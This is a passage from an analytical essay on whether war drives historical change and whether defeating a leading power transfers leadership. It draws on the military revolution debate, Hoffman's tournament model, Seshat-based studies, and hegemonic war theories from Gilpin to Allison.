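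### Black on dates and causes

The British historian Jeremy Black has criticised the theory since the early 1990s. He argues that the major changes came either in the Middle Ages or after 1660, and that Roberts's century saw only limited change. Parker's own figures give Black some support, as they show the French army more than tripling between the 1670s and the 1700s.

In 2022 Parker replied by adopting Rogers's model. He describes four bursts of change in land warfare: wall-breaking artillery in the 1430s, new fortresses in the 1520s, larger field armies in the 1540s, and volley fire by musketeers in the 1590s. He argues that these came together at Lützen in Saxony, where Gustavus Adolphus fought Wallenstein on 16 November 1632. Some 40,000 men took part and about 6,000 died. Archaeologists examined 47 skeletons from a mass grave there and found that bullets killed more of the men than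 blades did. They also recovered almost 3,000 bullets, most of a uniform musket calibre.

This is good evidence of what muskets did in one part of the battlefield, but it does not show that Lützen was the turning point. Parker says volleys had never before decided a battle, yet he also credits volley fire with the Swedish victory at Breitenfeld fourteen months earlier. His case for Lützen is stronger if the novelty was that both armies now used volley fire.

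Black also thinks that Roberts and Parker have the causal order wrong, and that stronger governments made larger armies possible. Parker had already partly conceded this in 1976, when he wrote that a growing bureaucracy was necessary both to create larger armies and to control them. He also noted that waves of administrative reform in the 1530s, the 1580s and the late seventeenth century coincided with growth in army size. This timing does not show whether the reforms or the larger armies came first. Jacob's *What Military Revolution?* (2022) adds that later research has not confirmed Parker's claims about fortresses and army sizes for every part of Europe. Armies and governments probably enlarged each other, and new weapons were one of several pressures on both.

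### Hoffman's tournament

None of this explains why Europeans kept improving gunpowder weapons more than others did. The technology came from China, and armies in Asia and the Middle East used it with skill. In *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, the economic historian Philip Hoffman argues that western European rulers spent heavily on these weapons because they were in a winner-take-all tournament. He argues that competition alone is not enough to explain the difference, because other regions had plenty of it.

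In the model two rulers compete for a prize worth *P*, such as a province or a trade route. They spend *z*₁ and *z*₂ units of military resources, and each wins with a probability equal to his share of the total. A unit costs the first ruler *c*₁ and the second *c*₂, and the cost is high where taxes are hard to raise. The first ruler's expected gain is

*P* × *z*₁/(*z*₁ + *z*₂) − *c*₁*z*₁

He keeps spending until one more unit would cost as much as it adds to his expected prize:

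*P* × *z*₂/(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² = *c*₁

The second ruler does the same, with the subscripts exchanged. Adding the two equations and rearranging gives total spending:

*z*₁ + *z*₂ = *P*/(*c*₁ + *c*₂)

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and a unit costs each ruler 1. Together they spend 100/2 = 50 units, 25 each, and their chances of winning are equal. Each ruler expects to win 50 on average and pays 25, for an expected net gain of 25.

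If the second ruler's cost rises to 4 because his nobles resist taxation, total spending falls to 100/5 = 20 units. The first ruler supplies 16 of them and wins four times out of five. The second supplies 4 at a cost of 16, and his expected prize is 20, so he expects to gain only 4. If he must first spend 10 to build an army and a tax office, he will not compete. The stronger ruler then takes the prize unopposed and has no reason to arm further. Spending is therefore highest when rivals are evenly matched and both can raise money cheaply.

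Spending improves weapons because armies learn by using them. In Hoffman's model, each unit of spending is a chance to find an improvement, and armies can copy the best one after the war. Suppose each attempt improves a weapon by between 0 and 10 per cent, with every value equally likely. The best of four attempts is 8 per cent on average, so ten wars with four attempts each make the weapon about 2.16 times as effective (1.08 to the tenth power). A single war with forty attempts improves it by just under 10 per cent on average. Frequent wars matter more than large ones in this example because each war starts with the best weapons from the last.

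Hoffman's explanation requires frequent war, heavy spending, reliance on gunpowder rather than older weapons, and few obstacles to adopting new ideas. He finds all four together without interruption only in western Europe, from about 1400. China was usually much larger than its neighbours, and early guns were of little use against its most dangerous enemies, nomadic horsemen. Indian rulers in the eighteenth century fought often but found it hard to raise money.

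Murray writes that during the civil wars of the sixteenth century, the Japanese were adapting to gunpowder as fast as the Europeans and built fortresses with similar features. Political unification then ended the competition, and after a disastrous war in Korea, Japan's leaders withdrew from foreign rivalries. Military innovation slowed, as the model predicts. Murray adds that Japan never developed a maritime economy like Britain's, a cause the model leaves out.

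The model's main weakness is that it takes as given how easily rulers can raise taxes. Tilly and others think western European rulers could do so easily because of earlier wars, so the tournament model may describe how Europe's lead grew better than it describes how that lead began. The model also gives little reason to treat a single defeat as decisive, because the loser can copy the winner's weapons before the next round.

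### China and the empires overseas

In *The Gunpowder Age* (2016), the historian Tonio Andrade argues that Chinese armies roughly matched European ones from the mid-sixteenth century until the early eighteenth. They too fought often and adopted foreign guns quickly. In 1662 the Chinese commander Koxinga forced the Dutch out of their main fort on Taiwan. Andrade grants that the Europeans had better fortresses and warships. In his account, a wide gap on land opened only during the long peace of the later eighteenth century, when the Qing dynasty had few dangerous enemies. The British exposed that gap in the Opium War.

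Parker accepts that other armies used volley fire. The Dutch method dates from a letter of December 1594, in which a cousin of Maurice explained how ranks could take turns firing and reloading. An Ottoman chronicle describes the sultan's infantry doing much the same in 1595, and a Chinese manual of the 1630s illustrates it. Parker argues that only the Dutch method led to battles like Lützen. That may be true, but it does not show whether a European army could have beaten a Chinese one in 1650. On present evidence, Andrade's case for parity on land looks sound. It also supports Hoffman, since Chinese weapons kept pace while China was fighting and fell behind when it stopped.

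The political scientist Jason Sharman makes a more radical objection. In *Myths of military revolution* he argues that the expeditions Europeans sent to Asia, Africa and the Americas lacked the features of the European military revolution. They had no mass armies and little of the fiscal machinery that supported such armies. Before the Industrial Revolution, in his view, Europeans expanded by finding local allies and, above all, by deferring to strong non-Western states.

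The Americas are the hardest case for this view, because the conquests there were so large. Pizarro attacked the Incas with only 170 men. He had guns and they did not, but Sharman's book *Empires of the Weak* attributes the Spanish conquests to local alliances and European diseases, according to a review in the New York Journal of Books. Jacob, who wants historians to abandon the idea of a military revolution, describes how Cortés depended on the Tlaxcaltecs and on disaffected subjects of the Aztecs. The East India Company likewise fought its Indian wars largely with Indian soldiers, though Jacob also credits its money and military organisation. Large-scale conquest did not require a European style of war, since the Ottomans, Mughals, Safavids and Chinese built sprawling land empires in the same period, a point StrategyPage reports from Sharman.

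Parker's strongest reply concerns naval power. Cortés had local allies once he landed, but he needed ships to cross the Atlantic, and even Jacob agrees that new naval technology made the early European successes possible. Fleets also let Europeans hold ports and tax trade in places where they could not have defeated the nearest large army. Ships explain how Europeans reached so many coasts and kept their footholds, while allies and disease explain much of what happened inland.

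The timing of European expansion is also evidence against a large early European lead in land warfare. Parker quotes an estimate that Europeans held 35 per cent of the world's land as colonies or former colonies in 1775, 67 per cent in 1878 and 84.4 per cent in 1914. More than half of the 1914 total came after 1775, when industry was beginning to give European armies steamships, railways and much better guns. Europe's overseas possessions in 1700 reflected sea power and alliances rather than better weapons on land, so an observer at the time would have been wrong to infer from them that European armies outclassed China's.

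## Whether war is the main driver or one cause among several

Ships, allies and disease all helped Europeans build their empires, so it is hard to say how much war contributed. The forecast's first premise, that war is the *main* cause of historical change, is hard to establish for the same reason. Supporting it requires comparing war with other causes over a long period and in more than one part of the world.

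### Seventeen explanations compared

*Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) is the most ambitious comparison of this kind. It uses Seshat, a databank of past societies, to follow 373 of them between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE. The societies occupied 35 places in ten world regions, and each region included places where complex societies arose early, late and in between. The study measures complexity by size (population, territory and largest town), by the number of levels in the hierarchy, and by how specialised the government was, for example whether it had full-time officials and judges.

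They then tested 17 possible predictors of complexity, including farm yields, irrigation, markets, money, class divisions, religion and military technology. They compared more than 100,000 models, one for each combination of these predictors.

Their method, *dynamic regression*, relies on the order of events. Large societies tend to have both good weapons and busy markets, so a correlation cannot show which of these made them large. The researchers instead predicted each society's complexity from its complexity and the other factors a century earlier. They credited a factor only if it improved the prediction, and they penalized each extra factor to keep the models simple.

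Farming and military technology performed best on all three measures. The strongest single predictor was a score for iron and cavalry, which is 0 for a society with neither, 1 for a society with one and 2 for a society with both. Models that combined farming with factors such as markets and public works fitted the data much worse.

For the size of societies, the best model was

*S*ₜ₊₁ = −0.24 + 1.2*S*ₜ − 0.04*S*ₜ² + 0.10*A* + 0.00002*L* + 0.16*M*

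Here *S*ₜ is size now and *S*ₜ₊₁ is size a century later, on a scale where 5 means roughly 100,000 people and 6 means a million. *A* is the farm yield in tonnes per hectare, *L* is the number of years since farming became common, and *M* is the score for iron and cavalry.

In a region that harvests one tonne per hectare and has farmed for 3,000 years, the model predicts that societies without iron or cavalry settle at about 36,000 people (4.56 on the log10 scale). If both arrive and nothing else changes, the size rises slowly towards a million people (6 on the scale). It reaches about 76,000 after one century and about 330,000 after four.

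This matches the broad pattern of Eurasian history. Turchin and colleagues found that empires of about three million square kilometres appeared three or four centuries after cavalry did, and that the largest empires then stayed near that size for almost two thousand years.

However, the equation does not show which of the two causes mattered more. It adds the effects of farming and weapons together, as if one could replace the other, so it predicts states of more than 200,000 people even with iron and cavalry but no harvest and no history of farming. The researchers regard farming as necessary for large states, but not sufficient. Almost a quarter of the regions that were farming by 500 BCE had produced no large state by 1500 CE. If large states needed farming, and weapons determined how large they grew, calling either one the main cause is largely a matter of wording.

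### What stands in for war

None of the 17 predictors measures war directly. The team tried to record how destructive wars were, but too much information was missing, so they used military technology instead, counting how many of 46 kinds of weapon, armour, fortification, metal and transport animal a society used. They reasoned that people pay for expensive defences when their neighbours threaten them. Where they had good records of how severe wars were, the two measures agreed closely.

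This general score was a weaker predictor than iron and cavalry, and its effect on the size of societies was too small to distinguish from zero. The case for war therefore rests heavily on these two inventions, which also had peaceful uses. Iron ploughs and axes increased harvests, and horses carried goods and messages. The spread of iron was so closely linked to that of cavalry that the researchers could not separate their effects. Some of the effect attributed to war in the model may be due to better farming and faster transport.

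The study's list of rival causes also had gaps. It covered trade mainly through a yes-or-no entry for marketplaces and a scale for types of money, so its test of trade was crude. It covered ideas through a few measures of religion and writing. It left out disease, so it cannot support the claim that war mattered more than disease.

The objections to the warfare theory that Big Think reports from an article in *Science* concern evidence, although Turchin told the journal that most archaeologists reject the theory because nobody likes such an ugly idea. The anthropologist William Taylor agreed that horses changed societies but said archaeologists still do not know when people began to ride them. The model moves in steps of a century, so an error of a few hundred years could change the order of cause and effect. The anthropologist Monique Borgerhoff Mulder doubted that cavalry could explain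 empires that arose 300 to 400 years later. The equation's prediction of slow growth partly addresses her objection, but many other developments during those centuries could also have contributed.

The Incas are the hardest case because they built a huge empire with neither iron nor horses. Turchin and colleagues suggest that llamas helped by carrying supplies, whereas the Aztecs, who had to move everything on foot, controlled less than 30,000 square kilometres. The historian Walter Scheidel is sympathetic to this kind of research, but in *Toward a New Universal History?* (Scheidel, 2026) he replies that llamas do little to explain such a large and diverse empire. He also accepts that the approach misses causes that work over shorter periods, and that historians could contribute there.

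A 2019 study of religion that used the Seshat databank was retracted two years later. It had treated missing records of moralising gods as evidence that a society had none, and correcting this reversed the result. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026) describe the case in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of the field that Turchin named, which tests mathematical models of history against data.

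In the military score, a society similarly counts as not having used a weapon if no evidence of its use survives. The researchers chose this rule openly because they wanted to measure use rather than knowledge. But large states with officials and scribes leave more evidence of everything, including weapons, so the rule could make the link between weapons and complexity look stronger than it was. The iron and cavalry score comes from separate data and does not depend on this rule.

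The study calls its results tentative and says that its method cannot prove causation, although its press release, *Theories on socio-political evolution put to the test* (2022), quotes Turchin's hope of putting failed theories to bed "once and for all". *Cliodynamics and State Origins Theory*, a critique of Turchin's later book, compares his conclusions with a separate dataset on chiefdoms and favours an explanation with many causes and several routes to the state. The 2022 study gives good reason to think that military technology helped large states to form and that theories which leave it out are incomplete, but much less reason to treat war as the main driver.

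### Where the weapons came from

If military technology helped to build large states, the next question is what produced military technology. Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021), in *Rise of the war machines*, applied the same method to the same 373 societies. They began with a simple theory of invention:

d*T*/d*t* = *kNT*

*T* is the stock of technology, *N* is the world's population and *k* is a constant. More people means more possible inventors, and a larger stock gives them more to combine, so doubling either one doubles the rate of invention.

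World population did predict later military technology, as did the existing stock of weapons and the arrival of iron and cavalry. Places near the Silk Routes, the trade routes across Eurasia, also advanced faster. Arabia, for example, had no large states in the early first millennium CE, yet it adopted much of the weaponry used elsewhere in Eurasia around 300, as the Roman and Persian empires drew it into their trade.

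The size of a state's population, the extent of its territory and the sophistication of its administration had no detectable effect on how advanced its weapons were a century later. Turchin and colleagues had expected them to matter. They concluded that a state's weapons depended more on the network of contact and rivalry it belonged to.

If merchants' routes carried new weapons, and those weapons helped large states to form, then trade was one cause of the effect that the 2022 study attributes to war. The routes also brought enemies into contact, so the data cannot separate the effect of trade from that of war. The finding also suggests that no state kept a military invention to itself for long, though "long" here means a century or more. The study cannot detect a twenty-year lead, which could be enough to decide a war.

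### Simulated empires

Turchin had earlier tested the warfare theory by simulation. Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013) proposed in *War, Space, and the Evolution of Old World Complex Societies* that the costly institutions that hold large societies together evolved under the pressure of war. Turchin wrote more bluntly in *Can Math Explain History* that societies with such institutions destroy those without them.

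The simulation covers Africa and Eurasia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE and divides the land into squares of 100 by 100 kilometres. Each farming square starts as a separate state. Every two years, states may attack a neighbouring square, and larger states with more cooperative institutions are more likely to win. These institutions tend to decay, and states that lose them are more likely to break up. Better military technology makes conquerors more likely to impose their institutions on the land they take. This technology starts at the edge of the steppe, the home of mounted warfare, and spreads through fighting.

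The simulation accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in how often each square had belonged to a large state. According to a magazine report reposted by the blog Afflictor, a model with farming and geography but no war accounted for about 16 per cent.

*Assessing Simulations of Imperial Dynamics and Conflict in the Ancient World* (Madge, Colavizza and colleagues, 2019) rebuilt the simulation and obtained a similar fit. It then changed one rule so that states prefer weaker neighbours as targets instead of choosing them at random. The table gives the share of the historical variation that each version explains.

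| Period | Original | Rebuilt | Preferring weak targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–500 BCE | 56% | 66% | 22% |
| 500 BCE–500 CE | 65% | 66% | 39% |
| 500–1500 CE | 48% | 49% | 26% |

With the new rule, large states quickly spread almost everywhere, and it no longer mattered where the military technology began. This is a serious problem because real rulers surely preferred weak victims to strong ones at least some of the time. The original version may match history partly because its random attacks make up for something else it leaves out, such as the alliances or distances that slowed real conquerors.

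Madge and colleagues also compared the simulation with facts it had not been built to match. Areas where it produced large states for long periods also had large city populations, and this match improved over time. The locations of its attacks corresponded poorly to those of historical battles, except for a limited match in Europe, the Middle East and North Africa. It did not reproduce the size and shape of particular empires such as Rome.

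The simulation makes it believable that war and the spread of cavalry could have produced the broad map of ancient empires. But even a perfect match with that map would not show how much they contributed compared with other causes, because simulated states can grow only through war. They cannot gain provinces by marriage, as the Habsburgs did, or by purchase.

### Everything changing together

The political scientists Levy and Thompson (2012), summarising their book *The Arc of War*, argue that war, weapons, political and military organisation, the economy and the threats that states face all change together, and that a large change in one brings about changes in the others. They deny that there is any single driver, but they call changes in political economy, above all the agricultural and industrial revolutions, "first among equals".

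They identify three periods when warfare escalated sharply, in southern Mesopotamia around 3000 BCE, in China and the eastern Mediterranean in the later first millennium BCE, and in the European system from about 1500 to 1945. Turchin and colleagues attribute the growth of larger states in roughly the same periods to bronze weapons, then iron and cavalry, and finally gunpowder. The two accounts agree fairly well on when the major changes came but differ over which of them to treat as primary.

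Levy and Thompson argue convincingly that industrial economies made wars between great powers ruinously expensive, which can explain why those powers stopped fighting one another after 1945. A theory that treats war as the main driver has more trouble explaining why war itself changed. But Levy and Thompson also say that war between leading powers was perhaps the main cause of change in the international system. War could have been the usual way power shifted between states, while economic change did more to shape how most people lived.

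### A test for attributing change to war

Several things make war look more important than it was. Historians choose turning points in hindsight, and a war with a date and a winner is a convenient marker for a slow change. People also forget wars that settled little. And because wars have causes, a change credited to a war may have been caused by the debt, famine or rivalry that started it.

War has also been so common that almost any change happened close in time to one. In the three centuries that Cederman and colleagues studied, European states started more than one war a year on average. A new crop, a religious movement or a banking crisis in those centuries would nearly always have come within a few years of the start of a war, whether or not the two were connected.

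A counterfactual test helps to guard against these errors:

1. Describe the change precisely enough to say what its absence would have looked like.
2. Remove the war, leave everything before it as it was, and ask whether a similar change would still have come within about a generation.
3. Do the same with the strongest rival cause, and look for places that experienced one cause without the other.

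War was the main cause only if removing it would have changed the outcome much more than removing the rival cause. If removing either would have prevented the change, both were necessary and there is no point in ranking them. The answers are judgements, and a limit of one generation is arbitrary, but anyone using the test has to say what the war is supposed to have done.

The Black Death reached Europe in 1347 and killed at least a third of the population within a few years. Workers became scarce, and in much of western Europe their wages rose and serfdom weakened. Disease was clearly the main cause of the labour shortage. The Hundred Years' War had already lasted ten years without producing one, and it is hard to see what else would have done so. The best-known link to war is the siege of Caffa, a Genoese trading port in Crimea, where plague broke out among the besieging Mongols in 1346.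 According to one chronicle, they threw the bodies of their dead over the walls. But ships from the Black Sea would very probably have brought the disease west without the siege. War did affect what followed, since a tax to pay for it set off the English rising of 1381. Plague alone did not determine the fate of serfdom, since lords in much of eastern Europe later tightened it.

War was part of the background to the Industrial Revolution, but there is no good case for calling it the main cause. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny dates from the 1760s, and Richard Arkwright's water frame and James Watt's patent for an improved steam engine both date from 1769, when Britain was at peace with its main rivals. Cotton cloth, the product that changed fastest, was mostly for civilians. Military work did help, because Watt's engine needed accurate cylinders, which John Wilkinson made with a method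 he had developed for boring cannon. Without the wars of the later eighteenth century, British industry would probably still have grown, though perhaps somewhat differently. Nobody can say with confidence what would have happened if Britain had also not fought the earlier wars that built its navy, public finances and overseas markets.

China turned to economic reform under Deng Xiaoping in 1978, two years after Mao Zedong died. Farming households gained control over their own plots, and coastal zones opened to foreign investment. The economy then grew by more than 9 per cent a year on average for three decades. China fought Vietnam in early 1979, but the leadership had already adopted the new course, so that war cannot have caused it. The failures of Maoist policy and the success of China's neighbours are much better explanations. Older conflicts still mattered, since the Communists had come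 to power through civil war and shared hostility to the Soviet Union had brought China closer to the United States. But the reforms needed foreign trade and investment, so they depended more on peace than on any new war.

The Soviet collapse of 1991 also came without a war between great powers. These examples show that not every great turning point needs a war. They can't show how often war was the main cause, because they are cases in which another cause was easy to see. A fair count would need a list of turning points compiled without regard to their causes, and no such list exists. China is the most relevant case for this forecast, and the change that made it a rival to the United States began with peacetime reform.

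### War as one of four levellers

Causes are easier to compare when they share a measurable outcome. *The Great Leveler* (Scheidel, 2017) makes this comparison for economic inequality and argues that large reductions have nearly always followed one of four kinds of violent shock: mass-mobilisation war, revolution, state collapse, or plague.

Japan is his clearest example of war reducing inequality. The richest 1 per cent received about 20 per cent of reported income in 1938 and about 6 per cent in 1945. Wartime controls and taxes cut the returns to capital, and inflation and bombing destroyed much of the capital itself. Plague reduced inequality by killing workers while leaving the land intact, so wages rose and rents fell. Revolutionaries seized property, and when states collapsed, the rich lost the offices and protection on which their wealth had depended.

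Most wars did not reduce inequality. In Scheidel's account, ordinary wars of conquest often made the winning side's elite richer, and war reduced inequality sharply only when governments mobilised whole societies, as in the two world wars.

The four shocks also overlap. The Bolsheviks took power in Russia during the First World War, and the Chinese Communists won their civil war after years of war with Japan. If those wars caused the revolutions, war accounts for a larger share of the levelling.

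The share of income going to the richest also fell in Britain and the United States during the Second World War, so the effect did not depend on losing. Like Japan, both countries mobilised on an enormous scale. A short war between great powers, fought by professional forces, could humiliate the loser without changing either society in this way.

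## Hegemonic wars and changes of leadership among great powers

A war might leave both societies much as they were and still change which of them leads the others. Robert Gilpin set out the best-known theory of how this happens in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). He defined a *hegemonic war* as a war among most of the great powers in a system that settles who leads it and by what rules. *The Theory of Hegemonic War* (Gilpin, 1988) traces the theory back to Thucydides, who wrote a history of the war between Athens and Sparta (431 to 404 BCE).

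### From Thucydides to Gilpin

Thucydides wrote that the real cause of the Peloponnesian War was the growth of Athenian power and the alarm this caused in Sparta. Gilpin turned the remark into a general account of hegemonic war. At first one state is clearly stronger than the rest and has arranged borders, trade and the ranking of states to suit itself. Wealth and technology then spread, and another state grows faster. As John Ikenberry explains in his introduction to *Power, order, and change in world politics* (2014), a book on Gilpin's legacy, the old order survives while the distribution of power that supported it wears away. Gilpin calls this mismatch *disequilibrium*. Both sides gather allies, any gain for one becomes a loss for the other, and a small crisis can start a war. The winners then build an order that fits the new distribution of power.

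In Gilpin's view, most wars grow out of distrust and a chain of moves and countermoves, and they leave the international system as it was. He distinguishes hegemonic wars by their scale, stakes and means. They involve nearly all the states in the system and are usually fought with unlimited means. They decide the system's leadership and structure, whatever the governments thought they were fighting about, and often how societies are run at home as well.

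In this account, technology changed what power consisted of before the war began. Sparta's leadership rested on farming and a land army. In the decades after the Greeks drove out the Persians, ships, trade and the money to hire crews came to matter more, and new walls around Athens cancelled much of Sparta's advantage on land. Athens' commercial elite could exploit the change. Sparta lived off the labour of the helots, an enslaved population, and its rulers feared that opening up their society would start a revolt. They came to believe that Athens would keep growing stronger relative to Sparta and decided to fight while they could still win.

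Sparta won the Peloponnesian War, although the new technology favoured Athens. Gilpin blames the Athenians for abandoning Pericles's cautious strategy. By the end Sparta also had a strong fleet, built largely with Persian money. Sea power helps explain why the two states fought over leadership, but Athens's early lead in it did not decide the result.

### Three modern cases and two concessions

Gilpin identifies three hegemonic wars in modern history. The first is the Thirty Years' War (1618–48), which ended the Habsburg attempt to dominate Europe and established a system of sovereign states. He connects the war with mobile artillery, professional infantry and the new bureaucratic state. He draws here on Michael Roberts's idea of a military revolution, so the doubts about Roberts's dates and causes affect this case too.

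Gilpin thinks the most important innovations in the second, the wars of the French Revolution and Napoleon (1792–1815), were organisational and political. Nationalism and mass conscription let France field armies that overwhelmed its enemies. France had these advantages first but still lost, and Britain's navy and trading interests then shaped the world economy for most of a century, while continental Europe settled into a balance of power.

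The third is the First World War, which industrial production and nationalism made far more destructive than any government had expected. Exhaustion and American intervention ended it. Gilpin regards the Second World War as a continuation of the same struggle, because the 1919 peace settlement did not reflect the real distribution of power.

A new order followed each of these wars, but not always a new leader. After 1648 no single state led Europe, and after 1945 there were two superpowers. Gilpin concedes that the theory does not predict the consequences of a hegemonic war. He also concedes, importantly for the forecast about defeated leaders, that the main beneficiary is frequently a rising power on the edge of the system that stayed out of the fighting. Sparta's supremacy lasted only until 371 BCE, when Thebes beat its army at Leuctra, and a generation later Macedon dominated Greece.

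Gilpin also admits that the theory cannot forecast when such a war will come or who will start it. He compares it to the theory of evolution, which in his view explains the past without making testable predictions. He therefore declined to make the prediction on which the forecast depends. If he is right about third parties, a war that exhausted both the United States and China might leave neither in the lead.

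### Parity, grievance and recovery from defeat

*Power transition theory*, which A. F. K. Organski proposed in the 1950s, is more specific about when war is likely. Organski and Kugler (1980), in *The War Ledger*, picture the world as a pyramid with one dominant nation at the top. They argue that war becomes likely when a great power that had no share in making the existing order, and gets little from it, comes close to the dominant nation's strength. This contradicts the older idea of a balance of power, which holds that peace is safest when rivals are about equally strong. Organski and Kugler expect the challenger to attack while it is still the weaker of the two.

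In their account, a country's power comes mainly from the size of its population, its economic productivity and its government's ability to draw on both. Alliances matter less than in balance-of-power theory, because a state can change its position through its own development. War can therefore result from a change in power that peacetime growth has already produced.

The theory requires dissatisfaction as well as near-equality, and some scholars think dissatisfaction matters more. *The problem is not a power transition* (Mazarr 2022) argues that a rising power's sense of grievance causes the danger, whether or not it overtakes the leader. Its example is Japan between the world wars, which felt denied its rightful place and became an aggressor. The correction is reasonable, since Japan's economy was far smaller than America's when it attacked Pearl Harbor. But grievance is hard to measure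 in advance, and a historian who knows that a state went to war will easily find evidence that it was dissatisfied.

Organski and Kugler also found that the losers of major wars suffered much more than the winners at first, but made up their losses in less than two decades. By then all the combatants were roughly where they would have been without a war. They called this recovery the *phoenix factor*.

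The claim that a defeated economy catches up with the path it would have followed without the war is stronger than the claim that it regains its prewar output. Suppose an economy would have grown by 3 per cent a year in peace, and defeat destroys 30 per cent of its output. If it then grows by 5.1 per cent a year, it passes its prewar level after about seven years but needs about eighteen to catch up with its peacetime path.

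In later work, Kugler and Marina Arbetman tested the economist Mancur Olson's explanation that defeat helped growth by breaking up entrenched interest groups. Their *Exploring the “Phoenix Factor” with the Collective Goods Perspective* (1989) found that developed countries recovered faster after greater economic destruction, but that the destruction of political structures added nothing to the explanation. *Demographic and Economic Consequences of Conflict* (2013) found that after the most severe wars since 1920, the most developed countries recovered within a generation, less developed ones recovered only in part, and the poorest fell into lasting poverty. Kugler took part in all three studies, so they do not independently confirm one another, but the pattern agrees with the contrast between Japan after 1945 and Paraguay after 1870.

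If the phoenix factor holds for a modern great power, defeat alone should not push its economy permanently below a rival's. Its long-run position would depend on the growth rates both countries would have had without the war. But a country's economy can recover without its former influence returning. West Germany and Japan became rich again under American protection, and neither recovered its old military role. Neither had led the world system, so their recovery cannot show whether a defeated leader would regain its position.

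### Long cycles and who inherits

In the political scientist George Modelski's theory of *long cycles*, one "world power" at a time has kept order on the oceans since about 1500. Each emerged from a generation of global war and led for roughly a century, until rivals caught up and another global war began. His collaborator William Thompson looked for evidence in counts of major warships. Goldstein (1988), in *The War/Hegemony Debate 2*, reports when Thompson found each new leader overtaking the old one at sea: 1602 for the Netherlands, 1676 for England and 1941 for the United States. To cover five centuries, Thompson had to change his definition of a major warship several times.

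The sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein proposed a similar succession but explained it by economic efficiency. He argued that a leading state gained an advantage first in production, then in commerce and finally in finance, and lost these advantages in the same order. He and Modelski disagree about which wars mattered. The table compares their lists with Gilpin's and shows which state each scholar thought emerged as leader.

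| War | Gilpin | Modelski | Wallerstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1494–1517 | – | Portugal | – |
| 1579–1609 | – | Netherlands | – |
| 1618–48 | No single leader | – | Netherlands |
| 1688–1713 | – | Britain | – |
| 1792–1815 | Britain | Britain | Britain |
| 1914–45 | United States and Soviet Union | United States | United States |

Modelski and Wallerstein agree on the last two hegemonic wars but on almost none of the earlier ones, because Modelski looks for wars that settled control of the sea, while Wallerstein looks for destructive wars on land. The evidence for a regular cycle is poor. There are so few cases that moving one changes the cycle's length, and Goldstein notes that Modelski never explained why it should last about a hundred years.

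None of Modelski's challengers, which were Spain, France under Louis XIV, France again under Napoleon, and Germany, inherited the leadership. Spain did take over Portugal in 1580, but the Dutch, who were in revolt against Spain, captured the Asian trade. The Dutch later held off France with English help, which in Modelski's account led to the transfer of leadership to Britain. Two centuries later Britain held off Germany with American help, and leadership passed to the United States. Wallerstein likewise observes that the new leader turned the old one into its junior partner.

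In Modelski's scheme, no leader lost its place to the power that defeated it. The closest case is Habsburg Spain, which lost a long struggle against the Dutch. Wallerstein counted the Habsburgs as a leading power in 1979 but had dropped them by 1983. The forecast assumes that the power that defeats a leader takes its place, but this has happened at most once on these lists.

War could weaken a leading state even when that state won. The historian Paul Kennedy argued in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987) that military strength depends on a productive economy, and that the side with greater resources has usually won long wars between coalitions. But a leading state acquires commitments worldwide and may keep paying for them after its share of world wealth has fallen. Kennedy called this "imperial overstretch".

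Thompson and Karen Rasler had found something similar in the history of public debt. Cheap credit helped the Dutch and the British defeat larger countries, but each victory left the winner with permanently higher debt, which later helped weaken its position. Kennedy worried that the United States was overstretched too, but it was the Soviet Union, which carried a much heavier military burden for its size, that broke up four years after his book came out.

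In *The Shield of Achilles* (2002), the American legal scholar Philip Bobbitt uses a broader idea of war. He defines an *epochal war* as a series of conflicts over one constitutional question, which kind of state people will accept as legitimate. He treats everything from 1914 to 1990 as a single Long War between fascist, communist and parliamentary states. His definition helps explain why peace settlements rewrite the rules for all states and not just the borders of the losers. But it also stretches the word "war" to cover more than forty years in which the United States and the Soviet Union avoided fighting each other directly.

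### Allison's sixteen rivalries

The political scientist Graham Allison brought Thucydides to a much larger audience with *Destined for War* (2017). He gave the name "Thucydides's Trap" to the danger that arises when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* (2015), which he and his colleagues at Harvard compiled, lists sixteen such rivalries from the last five hundred years, twelve of which ended in war.

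The total depends on which rivalries the project includes. MacDougall (2017), in a review essay that shares the book's title, *Destined for War*, points out that Allison had earlier cited eleven wars in fifteen cases. Allison also replaced one peaceful case with another between 2015 and 2017. The project's website listed fourteen more candidates, seven of which led to war. Adding them all would give nineteen wars in thirty cases, or 63 per cent instead of 75.

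The coding is also open to question. The case file lists the Habsburgs in the first half of the sixteenth century as both a rising power against France and the ruling power against the Ottoman Empire. The compilers can justify this because they treat western and eastern Europe as separate arenas. But if a researcher can choose the arena, almost any war between two strong neighbours could qualify as a clash between a rising and a ruling power.

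Hanania, in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, makes a related complaint about unclear definitions and adds that the count leaves out other possible causes of war. *Thucydides’ Trap or Alliance Trap*, an article in Columbia University's *Journal of International Affairs*, suggests that alliances are one such cause. It counts nine wars among the ten rivalries that involved alliances and three among the six that did not. If alliances made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in eight. Sixteen cases are too few to separate one cause from another, and Allison accepts that the data set is too small for statistical analysis.

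Even a perfect count would show only whether each rivalry led to war, while the forecast concerns who leads afterwards. England fought three wars with the Dutch Republic between 1652 and 1674, and according to the case file itself, Dutch dominance survived them. It ended after 1688, when the two countries had become allies. Sweden came out of the Thirty Years' War as the strongest state in northern Europe but did not replace the Habsburgs elsewhere on the continent. MacDougall proposes reviewing all the cases again to see which side achieved its aims, which would be more useful here than arguing further over whether the right number is eleven or twelve.

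### From Britain to the United States

Leadership passed from Britain to the United States without the two countries fighting each other over it, and Britain was on the winning side in both world wars. This makes it the hardest case for the view that a defeat marks a change of leadership.

The change began with British concessions. In 1895 the United States demanded that Britain accept arbitration of a border dispute between Venezuela and British Guiana, and the British government eventually agreed. In 1901 it gave up its treaty right to a share in any canal across Central America. In 1903 a British judge sided with the Americans in the dispute over Alaska's border with Canada. The Royal Navy also reduced its forces in the western Atlantic and the Caribbean, partly because the growing German fleet was much closer to home. Allison describes this as a policy of yielding to the Americans in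 every dispute with as much good grace as possible.

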